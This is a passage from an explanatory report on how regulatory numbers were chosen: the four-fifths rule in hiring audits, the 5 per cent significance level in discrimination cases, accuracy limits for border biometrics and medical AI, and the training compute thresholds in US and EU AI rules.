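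So a vendor cannot truthfully say that a scoring tool meets the four-fifths rule without saying where the employer will set the cutoff. Even a stated cutoff may not be enough, because an employer could screen with the lenient cutoff, report 0.82, and then interview only the people ranked highest. If it interviews only those who score more than one standard deviation above the higher-scoring group's average, the final ratio is 0.42.

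New York's use of the median solves part of this problem by letting auditors compare scoring tools at the same point. In the example, with equally large groups, about 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other score above the joint median, so the audit reports a ratio of 0.67 whatever cutoff the employer uses. But that ratio overstates the disparity when an employer lets most people through, and understates it when an employer takes only the top scorers.

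### What else an audit could measure

Raghavan and Kim would keep comparisons of selection rates in audits and add three measures. All three use data on outcomes for the people the model scores. A developer has this data before release, but nobody has it afterwards, because an employer using the tool never learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

- **Predictive validity** is how well the model predicts the outcome overall. For a yes-or-no tool this includes precision, the share of selected people who really do succeed, and recall, the share of potential successes that the tool selects. Developers should report these at the cutoff they expect employers to use.
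- **Differential validity** is the same information for each group separately. It would expose the tool that picks women at random, whose precision is 90 per cent for men and 40 per cent for women.
- **Subgroup calibration** asks whether the same score means the same thing for everyone. If men who score 70 stay in the job for two years more often than women who score 70, the score is biased in favour of women.

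All three measures rely on outcome data, which can itself be biased. If managers have been giving women unfairly low performance reviews, a model can predict those reviews accurately and score very well on all three. Raghavan and Kim want developers to document how they defined success and to look for signs of such bias, but they accept that technical methods won't always find it. Employers also have performance records only for people they hired, so past discrimination can affect who is in the data.

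They set no passing threshold for any of these measures, and they argue that passing an audit should never protect a firm from a later lawsuit, because immunity would reward firms for choosing convenient data. Their proposal gives regulators much more to examine, but someone still has to decide case by case how large a gap is too large, and a developer would know less in advance about whether its tool is acceptable.

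### What the ratio does well

The most persuasive defence of the selection ratio is that biased outcome data cannot distort it, because an auditor needs only the tool's decisions and each applicant's group to calculate it. If an employer trained its model on prejudiced hiring decisions, the three validity measures might all look fine, but the ratio would still show that the tool selects women at a lower rate than men, and the employer would have to explain why.

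Because the ratio is simple, it takes little work to compute, and two auditors with the same data will get the same answer. It also makes audits easier to compare, although differences in cutoffs and applicant pools limit the comparison.

Measuring a ratio can also lead firms to choose fairer models. Raghavan and Kim cite research showing that models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how they treat groups. A firm that never measures the gap between groups has no reason to prefer one of these models over another, but if it did, it might find a fairer model with almost no loss of accuracy.

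None of these advantages depends on 0.8. New York gets the comparability without a cutoff, and a fixed cutoff can give developers less reason to look for fairer models. A developer with a ratio of 0.81 has met the target and can stop, even if an equally accurate model with a ratio of 0.95 would be easy to build. The EEOC's warning about passing over less discriminatory algorithms was better designed in this respect because it applied at any ratio.

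### State rules

States that have written their own rules on automated hiring have mostly avoided a numerical test. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains no selection ratio and requires no bias audit. From January 2027, an employer must tell applicants that it uses an automated tool that materially influences its decisions. If the decision goes against an applicant, the employer has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong personal data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", have a person reconsider the decision. Existing discrimination law still applies, and complying with the act is no defence to a discrimination claim.

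The act replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) lists what the legislature dropped, including a duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and mandatory risk-management programmes. Colorado's approach therefore gives a rejected applicant information about one decision, but nobody has to calculate whether the tool rejects some groups more often than others.

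Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a stand-in for protected characteristics, according to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment* (2026). Employers must also give notice that they use AI. Illinois proposed rules on what the notice should contain, but Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that the state withdrew them in June.

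California comes closest to requiring a statistical check. Its employment rules, in force since October 2025, prohibit automated systems that discriminate and, according to National Law Review, make evidence of anti-bias testing expressly relevant to a claim. An employer can cite careful testing in its defence and may have to explain a failure to test. Akin Gump's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) explains that employers must keep the data from automated decisions for at least four years, so plaintiffs have data from which to calculate a ratio.

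Separate California privacy rules, which start in January 2027, require some businesses to let people either opt out of fully automated decisions or appeal them to a human. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes an exception for hiring tools that assess only a person's ability to do the job and that work for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The exception requires both validity and fairness, as Raghavan and Kim recommend, and again sets no numeric threshold.

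Texas's AI law, by contrast, requires intent to discriminate and provides that a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. Even a ratio of 0.3 would not by itself prove a violation.

### Does the number transfer?

The four-fifths rule applies to an algorithm just as it does to a written test when an employer calculates the ratio from its own applicants, at the cutoff it really uses. It fits much less well when a vendor calculates the ratio from test data, or when a toolkit applies 0.8 to medical spending. For some products the ratio has no clear meaning. When software searches a platform and recommends ten people to a recruiter, nobody has applied, and the vendor can change the ratio by deciding whether the pool is everyone on the platform or only people in the same industry. Software that writes a summary of each candidate doesn't select anybody, though its wording may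 well affect who gets the job.

The ratio was only loosely related to harm even for paper tests, because selectivity affected them in the same way. Scale changes the relation further. In 1978, a worker who failed one firm's unfair test could apply to another firm. If both firms use the same software, a gap that would be modest at one employer can affect an applicant's chances across much of the job market. In a lawsuit over Workday's screening software, Derek Mobley alleges that it repeatedly screened him out on the basis of race, age and disability after he applied for more than 100 jobs, according to National Law Review. The publication also reports that Workday disclosed that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software.

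False alarms become rarer, though, as the number of applicants grows, and a widely used tool may process many. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women who each have a 25 per cent chance of selection, even a stricter cutoff of 0.9 would almost never flag the tool by chance.

The consequences of error have probably also shifted in favour of a stricter screen than 0.8. In the 1970s, a false alarm could lead to an expensive validation study. A developer who already holds outcome data can now run at least a basic check for much less, while a missed case can affect applicants at many employers at once. The number's history gives no reason to avoid a stricter screen. Watkins and Chen quote an anecdotal account in which California's committee chose 80 per cent as a compromise between members who wanted 70 and members who wanted 90.

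The consequence of a ratio below 0.8 has changed most. Under the federal guidelines, an employer with a low ratio had to show that its test was related to the job. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that whether a tool is related to the job is still the right question to ask of an algorithm. A developer who follows the usual toolkit procedure instead adjusts the data or the model until the ratio rises, and never has to check whether the tool predicts job performance. The ratio could serve as a screen again if a low result led to the validity checks that Raghavan and Kim propose, but the developer would then need a new reason for setting the threshold at 0.8.

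## The 5 per cent significance level and accuracy targets

In discrimination cases, the usual alternative to the four-fifths ratio is a significance test, most often at the 5 per cent level. That figure is almost fifty years older than the ratio, and Ronald Fisher, who popularised it, explained his choice in print. Fisher was a statistician at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station, and he needed a way to tell whether a difference between two plots of land came from the treatment or from chance differences in soil and weather.

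### Fisher's reasons

In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, Fisher (1925) based his limit for significance on the normal distribution, whose standard deviation measures the typical size of chance fluctuations. By chance alone, a result falls more than one standard deviation from its expected value about once in three trials, more than two about once in 22, and more than three once in 370. The one-in-20 (5 per cent) point is at 1.96 standard deviations. Because that is nearly 2, Fisher thought it a convenient limit for judging whether a deviation was significant.

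The limit also fitted existing habits. Scientists at the time often measured uncertainty in "probable errors", each about two-thirds of a standard error, and Fisher noted that three probable errors were almost the same as two standard errors.

Fisher also argued on practical grounds that a researcher who used this limit would follow up a false lead only once in 22 trials, even with only the statistics as a guide. Researchers would still miss small effects in small experiments, but he thought the remedy was more data, because lowering the standard would not help.

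In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) explained the 5 per cent level with a farming example, which PharmTech, a pharmaceutical trade magazine, reprints. Suppose an acre treated with manure yields 10 per cent more than its neighbour. If the two acres had never differed by that much in twenty years of identical treatment, the result is on the verge of being significant. Fisher described 5 per cent as his personal preference and suggested one in 50 or one in 100 for readers who wanted a stricter level.

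Fisher thought scientists should accept a fact only once they had an experiment that would reach the 5 per cent level nearly every time they ran it. *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes him on this and also quotes a 1929 remark in which he called the level "arbitrary, but convenient". Fisher therefore used the level to decide which results to pursue, and relied on repeating the experiment for proof. A court looking at an employer's past hiring has one set of records and cannot run the experiment again.

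### "Two or three standard deviations"

The Supreme Court took up the idea in a case about juries. Rodrigo Partida, whom a Texas court had convicted of burglary with intent to rape, argued that Hidalgo County kept Mexican-Americans off its grand juries. They made up 79.1 per cent of the population. Over 11 years the county had summoned 870 people for grand jury service, and 339 of them had Spanish surnames. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court compared these figures with what random selection would produce:

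expected number = 870 × 0.791 ≈ 688

standard deviation = √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12

gap = (688 − 339) / 12 ≈ 29 standard deviations

A footnote in the opinion gives the rule that, in large samples, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would lead a social scientist to doubt that the selection was random. The gap in this case was 29 standard deviations, so the Court didn't need to choose between two and three, or to justify either. On Fisher's figures, though, a random selection falls outside two standard deviations once in 22 trials and outside three once in 370, so the three-deviation limit produces about one-seventeenth as many false alarms.

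The consequences were also more serious than in Fisher's field trials. The gap, together with a selection method that gave officials a lot of discretion, created a presumption of intentional discrimination. Texas had to rebut that presumption but offered almost no evidence, so Partida won.

Later that year, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the footnote to employment law in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). Hazelwood, a suburban district near St Louis, had hired 405 teachers in two years, of whom 15 were Black. Black teachers made up 15.4 per cent of all teachers in the county and city together, but 5.7 per cent without the city, which was trying to maintain a teaching staff that was half Black. With the city included, the number of Black hires expected by chance was about 62, and the gap was more than six standard deviations. Without the city, the expected number was 23,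 and the gap was less than two standard deviations.

The result depended far more on the choice of labour market than on whether the threshold was two or three standard deviations. The justices sent the case back for the trial court to decide which labour market to use for comparison, and added that they were not requiring precise calculations of significance.

Justice Stevens, who dissented, reported a law clerk's calculation that random hiring had only about a 5 per cent chance of producing a shortfall as large as 15 against an expected 23. The majority put the same gap at less than two standard deviations, which is not significant by Fisher's rule. Both can be right, because the clerk seems to have counted only shortfalls, while Fisher's rule also counts surpluses of the same size, which roughly doubles the probability.

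Lower courts then had to apply the footnote to closer cases. In *Boykins v. Maggio*, a federal appeals court calculated a gap of 1.56 standard deviations for people called to jury service and 2 for those who served, and a rule of "two or three" doesn't settle whether a gap of 2 is large enough.

Meier, Sacks and Zabell's *What Happened in Hazelwood* (1984) objects to relying on the test alone, because the test assumes that each hire is an independent random draw, and hiring rarely works like that. Suppose 60 of 100 white applicants pass a test and 40 of 100 Black applicants do. If all 200 results are independent, the gap is 2.83 standard errors, which is clearly significant. If the applicants come in groups of four who pass or fail together, perhaps because they trained together, each side has only 25 independent results. The gap then falls to 1.41 standard errors, although the pass rates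 haven't changed.

### What large samples do to the test

Fisher meant his limit for experiments with little data, whereas an automated hiring tool may score hundreds of thousands of people. Suppose a tool passes 50 per cent of men and 49 per cent of women, a selection ratio of 0.98. The gap in standard errors grows with the square root of the number of applicants, so with a hundred times as many applicants, the same one-point gap equals ten times as many standard errors.

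| Applicants of each sex | Gap in standard errors | Significant at 5 per cent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | No |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | No |
| 100,000 | 4.5 | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | Yes |

Large employers had this problem before machine learning. In a 1979 case that *What Happened in Hazelwood* cites, Southwestern Bell promoted clerks using a test that 89.5 per cent of Black candidates and 96.6 per cent of white candidates passed. The gap was 3.94 standard errors, well past "two or three", but the trial judge did not think it substantial, and the appeals court agreed. The article also calculates that an employer with 320 applicants from each group, and true pass rates of 65 and 70 per cent, has about a 23 per cent chance of showing an adverse impact, while a very large employer with a small gap is nearly certain to show one.

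Frequent testing adds another kind of false alarm. A company that compares 20 groups in a perfectly fair system, each at the 5 per cent level, has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one significant difference if the comparisons are independent. A researcher running one trial a season can tolerate Fisher's one false lead in 22, but monitoring software can run 22 tests in a morning.

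Significance testing is still useful despite both problems. It protects a small employer from accusations based on a handful of hires, and a stricter level can allow for repeated tests. But a regulator cannot determine whether a one-point gap matters by choosing a different level.

### Four meanings of accuracy

For many AI systems, lawmakers care less about gaps between groups than about how often the system is wrong. The simplest measure is overall accuracy, the share of cases the system gets right, but it can be very misleading when the system is meant to detect something rare. If 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, software that declares everyone healthy is 99 per cent accurate even though it misses all 100 of them.

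Using two separate error rates avoids this. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that are flagged, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases that are missed. If a second program flags 90 of the 100 sick patients and 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones, its false-negative rate is 10 per cent and its false-positive rate is 5 per cent. Its overall accuracy is about 95 per cent, lower than the useless program's.

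A target for only one of these error rates is easy to meet. A developer can reach a false-positive rate of zero by flagging nobody, and most systems have an adjustable setting that lowers one rate while raising the other. A meaningful target has to set both rates, or set one and limit the other.

The fourth approach compares the system with people doing the same job. This comparison has its own difficulties, though it seems to show how much error is acceptable.

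### Article 15 and the missing standard

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software and some biometric systems, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lives. It does not set a figure or specify a measure. The provider must state the system's accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

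Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts from the EU-funded standards project StandICT.eu, lists accuracy as the sixth item in the Commission's request to the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. If a company follows the finished standard, its system is presumed to comply with the law.

By December 2026, no standard on accuracy had been finished. CEN and CENELEC (2025) had announced an exceptional, temporary measure in October 2025 to speed up their AI work. The first part of their "trustworthiness framework", on logging, went out for consultation in May 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). They had planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in the second part, but that part now covers transparency, and accuracy has moved to a separate fourth part. Work on the fourth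 part started on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* summarises this fourth part as a document that provides terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance and is not specific to any sector. The summary mentions no numbers. A standard with that scope could sensibly specify how providers should choose, test and report a measure, but it could hardly set one error rate for both exam marking and border control.

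### The error rates at Europe's borders

EU law does set exact accuracy targets where it deals with a single system. The Entry/Exit System uses fingerprints and faces to record visitors from outside the EU as they cross the EU's external borders. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets separate limits for verification, which compares a traveller with one stored record to check that they are the same person, and identification, which searches the whole database for a match.

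| Task | Permitted rate of false matches | Permitted rate of missed matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification by fingerprint | 0.05% | Below 0.5% |
| Verification by face | 0.05% | Below 1% |
| Identification by fingerprint | 0.1% | Below 1.5% |
| Identification by face and fingerprint | 0.1% | Below 1% |

The European Commission chose these figures, and a committee on the border system gave its opinion on them. The decision's recitals explain why the system needs specifications but give no reason for these values.

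In 2015 eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border databases, tested the equipment on 58,000 travellers at 18 crossing points in 12 countries, according to its *Smart borders the results in brief*. This pilot provided some evidence, but the annexes to eu-LISA's *Smart Borders Pilot Final Report* (2015) show how limited it was. In the face tests, each vendor set its own false acceptance rate, between 0.1 and 1 per cent, so the later limit of 0.05 per cent is stricter than any setting in those tests. The pilot also assumed that every traveller carried a genuine passport, so it could measure how often the equipment turned away honest people but not how often it let impostors through.

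For fingerprint searches the change went the other way. Vendors predicted how their systems would perform on a database of 100 million travellers, assuming a false-positive rate "several orders of magnitude below 1%". The final limit of 0.1 per cent is only one order of magnitude below 1 per cent. There may have been good engineering reasons for both changes, but the decision doesn't record them.

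The monitoring of these limits is better than the explanation for them. Eu-LISA must measure the error rates on real travellers at least monthly. To find false positives, the system searches for a traveller after excluding that traveller's own record, so any match must be wrong. Few accuracy rules for AI have such a clear test, and this one would still work if the Commission changed the limits.

### Why the same error rate can be good or terrible

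Suppose police cameras with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent scan 100,000 people, ten of whom are wanted. The system flags nine of the ten, but it also flags about 100 of the 99,990 people who are not wanted. More than nine in ten of its alerts are therefore wrong.

The share of alerts that are correct depends on how many wanted people walk past, even though the false-positive rate does not. If 1,000 of the 100,000 were wanted and the system found 900 of them, it would still raise about 99 false alarms, and nine in ten alerts would be correct. Statisticians call the share of wanted people in the crowd the base rate. *What Happened in Hazelwood* makes the same point about a smudged fingerprint that one person in 10,000 would match. In a city of a million, about 100 people would match it, so without other evidence the chance that any one of them left the print is about 1 in 100.

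When a system checks one traveller against one passport, the same 0.1 per cent false match rate means that it accepts an impostor once in every 1,000 impostor attempts. If ten of 100,000 travellers carry somebody else's passport, the chance that even one gets through is about 1 per cent, which is an excellent result. A different limit covers honest travellers whom the system fails to match. Under the Commission's 1 per cent limit for faces, a border post that checks 100,000 travellers could send almost 1,000 honest ones to an officer.

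So a false match harms different people in the two tasks. In a search it puts an innocent person under suspicion, while in a passport check it lets an impostor through.

A search also involves many more comparisons. If a system made false matches at the verification limit of 0.05 per cent while comparing each passer-by with a list of 10,000 faces, it would produce five false matches per person on average. To keep false alarms down to 0.1 per cent of searches, it could afford only about one false match in 10 million comparisons. With 100 million records, it could afford one in 100 billion. (This assumes that errors in different comparisons are independent, which isn't quite true of faces, because relatives look alike.)

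A precise threshold can still have an unclear denominator. The Entry/Exit regulation defines the false-positive identification rate as the proportion of returned matches that belong to somebody other than the traveller. Read literally, a limit of 0.1 per cent allows one wrong match in every 1,000 matches, and the police system above, with 100 wrong matches out of 109, would fail by a wide margin. Under the Commission's measuring procedure, however, the rate appears to be the share of searches that go wrong, and the police system would pass.

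### Operating points for police and doctors

Real police systems can do better than the example. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the live facial recognition software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. The software gives each comparison a similarity score, and police choose the minimum score that triggers an alert. At a minimum of 0.6, it recognised 89 per cent of the people on the watchlist. It wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist held 10,000 faces, and about one in 60,000 when it held 1,000.

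If ten wanted people are among 100,000 passers-by, either list gives about nine correct alerts, but the longer list gives about 17 false ones and the shorter list about two. Police can therefore make alerts much more reliable by shortening the list, without changing the software or the setting. The 0.6 setting has no fixed meaning in other products, because another company's software may score the same pair of faces on a different scale.

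The laboratory treated 0.6 as a dividing line for reasons of fairness. At lower settings the software wrongly flagged Black people more often than others, and at 0.6 the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But the software also produced very few false alarms at 0.6, so the test could easily have missed a real imbalance, which is the small-sample problem that Fisher described. A police force that scans millions of faces will eventually collect enough errors to show whether the imbalance exists.

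Medical regulators accept much higher error rates. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that checks retinal photographs for eye damage caused by diabetes without a doctor interpreting them. Before the main trial, which enrolled 900 patients at primary care clinics, the investigators set targets of finding at least 85 per cent of patients with the disease and clearing at least 82.5 per cent of those without it. The software achieved about 87 and 90 per cent respectively.

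The second goal allows a false-positive rate of 17.5 per cent, 175 times the limit for searches at the EU border. That rate was reasonable because about a quarter of the patients whose results the investigators could analyse had the disease. Of every 1,000 such patients, software that barely met both goals would correctly flag 204 and wrongly flag 133, so most referrals would be right. A false alarm leads to an eye examination, which most people with diabetes should have regularly anyway. In a population where one person in 1,000 had the disease, the same software would produce more than 200 false alarms for each case it found.

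### "As good as a human"

Comparing a system with people seems to avoid picking a number. If society already accepts the error rate of doctors or drivers, a machine that does no worse should be acceptable too. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes close to this approach. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim, among other things, for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

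The choice of which people to compare a machine with matters a lot. Average crash figures include drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers, so a car could beat the average and still be more dangerous than a sober adult who pays attention. The British wording sets a higher standard, but nobody publishes a separate crash rate for careful and competent drivers, so somebody will have to estimate one. In medicine, the gap between a specialist and an overworked general practitioner can be just as wide. The right comparison is usually with whoever would do the job if the machine didn't. For a patient who would otherwise get no eye examination, software somewhat worse than a specialist may be a large improvement.

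A comparison between software and doctors must also use a similar mix of cases. Suppose doctors miss 2 per cent of easy cases and 30 per cent of hard ones, while the software misses 4 and 35 per cent. The software is worse at both. But if its trial contains 90 per cent easy cases, it misses 7.1 per cent overall, while doctors at a referral hospital where half the cases are hard miss 16 per cent. Comparing the two published figures would favour the software. The IDx-DR trial avoided this problem by having the software and a specialist reading centre assess the same patients. However, the trial treated the reading centre's assessments as the correct answers, so it did not show how often an ordinary doctor would have been wrong.

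Two readers with equal error rates may also make quite different mistakes. Suppose a doctor and a program each miss 10 of 100 tumours, and a patient is referred if either of them raises the alarm. If their errors are independent, together they miss one tumour. If the program was trained on the doctor's own diagnoses and misses the same ten, it adds nothing. A weaker program that misses 20 tumours, independently of the doctor, would bring the joint total down to two. For a second reader, then, "as good as a human" can favour the wrong product. (Referring everyone whom either reader flags also produces more false alarms, so the comparison needs those figures too.)

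When the program replaces the doctor, many hospitals can make the same errors. A thousand doctors who each miss 10 per cent of tumours will mostly miss different ones, so a patient who seeks a second opinion has a good chance of a correct diagnosis. If every hospital runs the same program, and it reliably misses one unusual kind of tumour, the second opinion will be wrong too. The developer can correct that fault everywhere with one update, which is impossible with a thousand doctors, but somebody has to notice it first, and the overall error rate may look no worse than before.

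## How training compute thresholds were chosen

In 2023, lawmakers in Washington and Brussels who wanted to regulate the most advanced general-purpose models chose to measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers know this number much earlier than a model's error rate, which can't be measured until the model exists. It is also unclear which errors to count when people use a model for thousands of different tasks.

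### Counting the operations

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Its training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then does about twice that work to calculate how each parameter should change. That comes to six operations per parameter per token:

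training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations

which is 60 per cent of the EU's threshold and 6 per cent of California's. If the developer doubled the amount of text, the model would cross the EU line. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only that part counts.)

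A developer can also estimate a model's training compute from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training at the time, could do 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Real training runs operate well below full speed. At 40 per cent of full speed, training the model above would take about 8,000 of these chips ten weeks.

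Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* made the mistake in 2024, when it reported the American threshold as 10^26 calculations per second, a speed far beyond any computer at the time.

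There is less agreement about which operations to include. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the research linking compute to performance is about pre-training, and because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. They also found that fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest addition they knew of was 14 per cent. That last argument has weakened as developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning. The EU and California count later training, and the EU's recitals also include the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

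Heim and Koessler don't think the exact method matters much, since the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 14 per cent error equals about five weeks of growth. This is a fair point for a regulator watching the whole industry. But if a developer's model comes out at 9 × 10^24 by one method and 1.03 × 10^25 by another, the choice of method determines whether the model is presumed to pose a systemic risk.

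### Why lawmakers chose compute

Compute was chosen mainly because of a set of findings known as scaling laws. As developers increase training compute, along with parameters and data, a model's loss (its error in predicting text outside its training data) falls along a fairly smooth curve. The model's abilities improve less regularly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions scored almost zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 training operations.

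Some researchers think sudden jumps in ability as models grow are an illusion created by all-or-nothing scoring. Larger models get closer to the right answer to a sum, but they score zero until they get it exactly right. But often only complete success matters, as it would for a model designing a pathogen. Either way, lawmakers had a reason to examine unusually large models before anyone knew what they could do. However, the scaling laws don't predict how much compute the next jump will take, so they can't support one particular threshold.

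Compute also had practical advantages over the alternatives. A developer can tune a model to score just below a benchmark cutoff without making it much less useful, but using less compute generally makes a model worse if the training methods stay the same. Companies plan large runs carefully because they are expensive, so they can estimate the total compute before they start. The expense also keeps most universities and start-ups out of scope. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer rented, and for how long, without looking at the customer's model or data. Regulators have yet to use this information to check compute independently, but an independent check of a model's abilities would be much harder to design.

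### The American figures

In a July 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI, Markus Anderljung and colleagues wrote that "one simple approach" would be to treat any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example 10^26 FLOP", as potentially dangerous enough to regulate. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* quotes the paper.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 less than four months later. The text in the Federal Register (2023) has three compute figures:

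- 10^26 operations for any model
- 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA
- 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster, meaning a set of machines in one data centre joined by very fast networking

Developers of models above either of the first two figures had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures, who held the finished model, and the results of any tests for dangerous abilities. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order did not require permission to train or release a model.

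All three figures were placeholders, to be used only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions, which the Secretary was then supposed to update regularly. The section that sets the figures gives no reasons for them. The drafters may have taken 10^26 from the July paper, but there is no direct evidence for this, and a round number just above the training compute of the largest existing models would have occurred to several people independently.

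The best clue to what the drafters wanted is that no model on the market in October 2023, including GPT-4, had reached the general threshold of 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler describe the American thresholds as designed for future models. The general threshold exempted existing models and gave the government notice of later ones that crossed it.

The cluster figure fits with this, because the smallest reportable cluster could train the smallest reportable model in a plausible amount of time. Running at 10^20 operations per second, it would reach 10^26 in a million seconds, or about 12 days. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, it would take about a month. The order combined the two figures in a separate provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies. That provision treated a model as potentially useful for cyberattacks if its training used more than 10^26 operations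 and ran on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second.

The biology threshold is harder to explain. It was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because models of proteins and DNA are smaller and a dangerous one might need much less compute. But according to Heim and Koessler, specialised biological tools usually use about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models. By July 2024, outside researchers had estimated that one biological model exceeded the biology threshold, while no general-purpose model had officially reached the general threshold of 10^26.

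Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is the right measure for AI tools for biology. There is little research on scaling laws in biology, data quality seems to matter more than it does for general-purpose models, and so many laboratories could afford the training runs involved that oversight might become impractical. They are a little more open to a threshold for language models trained on biological sequences, although the evidence there is thin too. The main justification for compute thresholds in general-purpose AI was that more compute reliably produced more ability, and this has not been established in biology.

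### How Brussels arrived at 10^25

The EU's institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act at the same time. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that compute came up late in the discussion, and that negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. The highest is 100,000 times the lowest, so they can't all have been estimates of the same danger.

Google (2023) told negotiators in an October position paper that compute, training data and user numbers were all unsuitable criteria. It wanted rules for general-purpose AI to cover only high-risk applications, with a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. Google was developing such models itself, so it had an interest in the outcome.

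On 28 November, the Spanish presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, circulated a compromise. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) used 10^26, the same figure as the American order issued a month earlier. A second presumption covered models with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. In the political agreement negotiators reached on 8 December, the compute figure was 10^25, and the number of business users was instead one of several factors the Commission could consider.

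The threshold had fallen from 10^26 to 10^25 in about ten days, and no public document from the negotiations seems to explain why. A possible reason is that the draft defined "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the most advanced model in the world had to qualify. The presumption would have covered no model at 10^26, so 10^25 fits the definition much better.

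Accounts from the time support this reading. Verdict reported that, according to experts, only GPT-4 met the new threshold. Hacker (2023), a law professor who favoured regulating such models, put ChatGPT and Google's Bard at around 10^24, below GPT-4 and Google's new Gemini. The threshold therefore fell between the best models and the ones most people were using. The Commission was vaguer in public. At a press conference described in Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, it said it had chosen the criterion to include important generative models, but that companies were best placed to assess whether theirs were covered.

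The European Commission's later Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, is clearer that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. This gives a reason for both the choice of compute and the value of the threshold, which the American order did not do. But it ties the value to the state of the industry in late 2023, and the most advanced models are not necessarily dangerous.

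### The second European figure

The Act also puts lighter duties, such as technical documentation, on providers of every general-purpose model, but it left unclear how general a model had to be to qualify. The recitals suggested that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count. The European Commission (2025) consulted on guidelines to clarify this. The guidelines are not binding, but they explain how the Commission will apply the law.

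The consultation draft proposed presuming that a model was general-purpose if its training compute exceeded 10^22 operations (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). A developer could rebut the presumption. *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models Becoming Applicable*, by De Boel, Mithal and colleagues, gives the example of a model that can only transcribe speech, which would not count as general-purpose however much compute was used to train it. The final guidelines of 18 July 2025 raised the threshold to 10^23 and, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026), apply it to models that generate text, images or video.

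The Commission probably raised its threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP because the draft figure covered too many models. A model with a billion parameters passes 10^22 after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens but needs about 17 trillion to pass 10^23, so the final version excludes many small models that the draft would have included. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) treats the increase as an example of the criteria evolving with technology, but that can explain only part of it. The largest training runs grow about fourfold a year, which is a factor of about 1.4 over the three months between the draft and the final version, and the Commission raised its figure tenfold.

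In the EU guidelines, 10^23 indicates that a model is general enough to require documentation. The law presumes systemic risk only when a model uses a hundred times more compute. The 10^23 figure for biology in the American order is unrelated, and marked specialised models that might be dangerous.

### What the thresholds cost to reach in 2024

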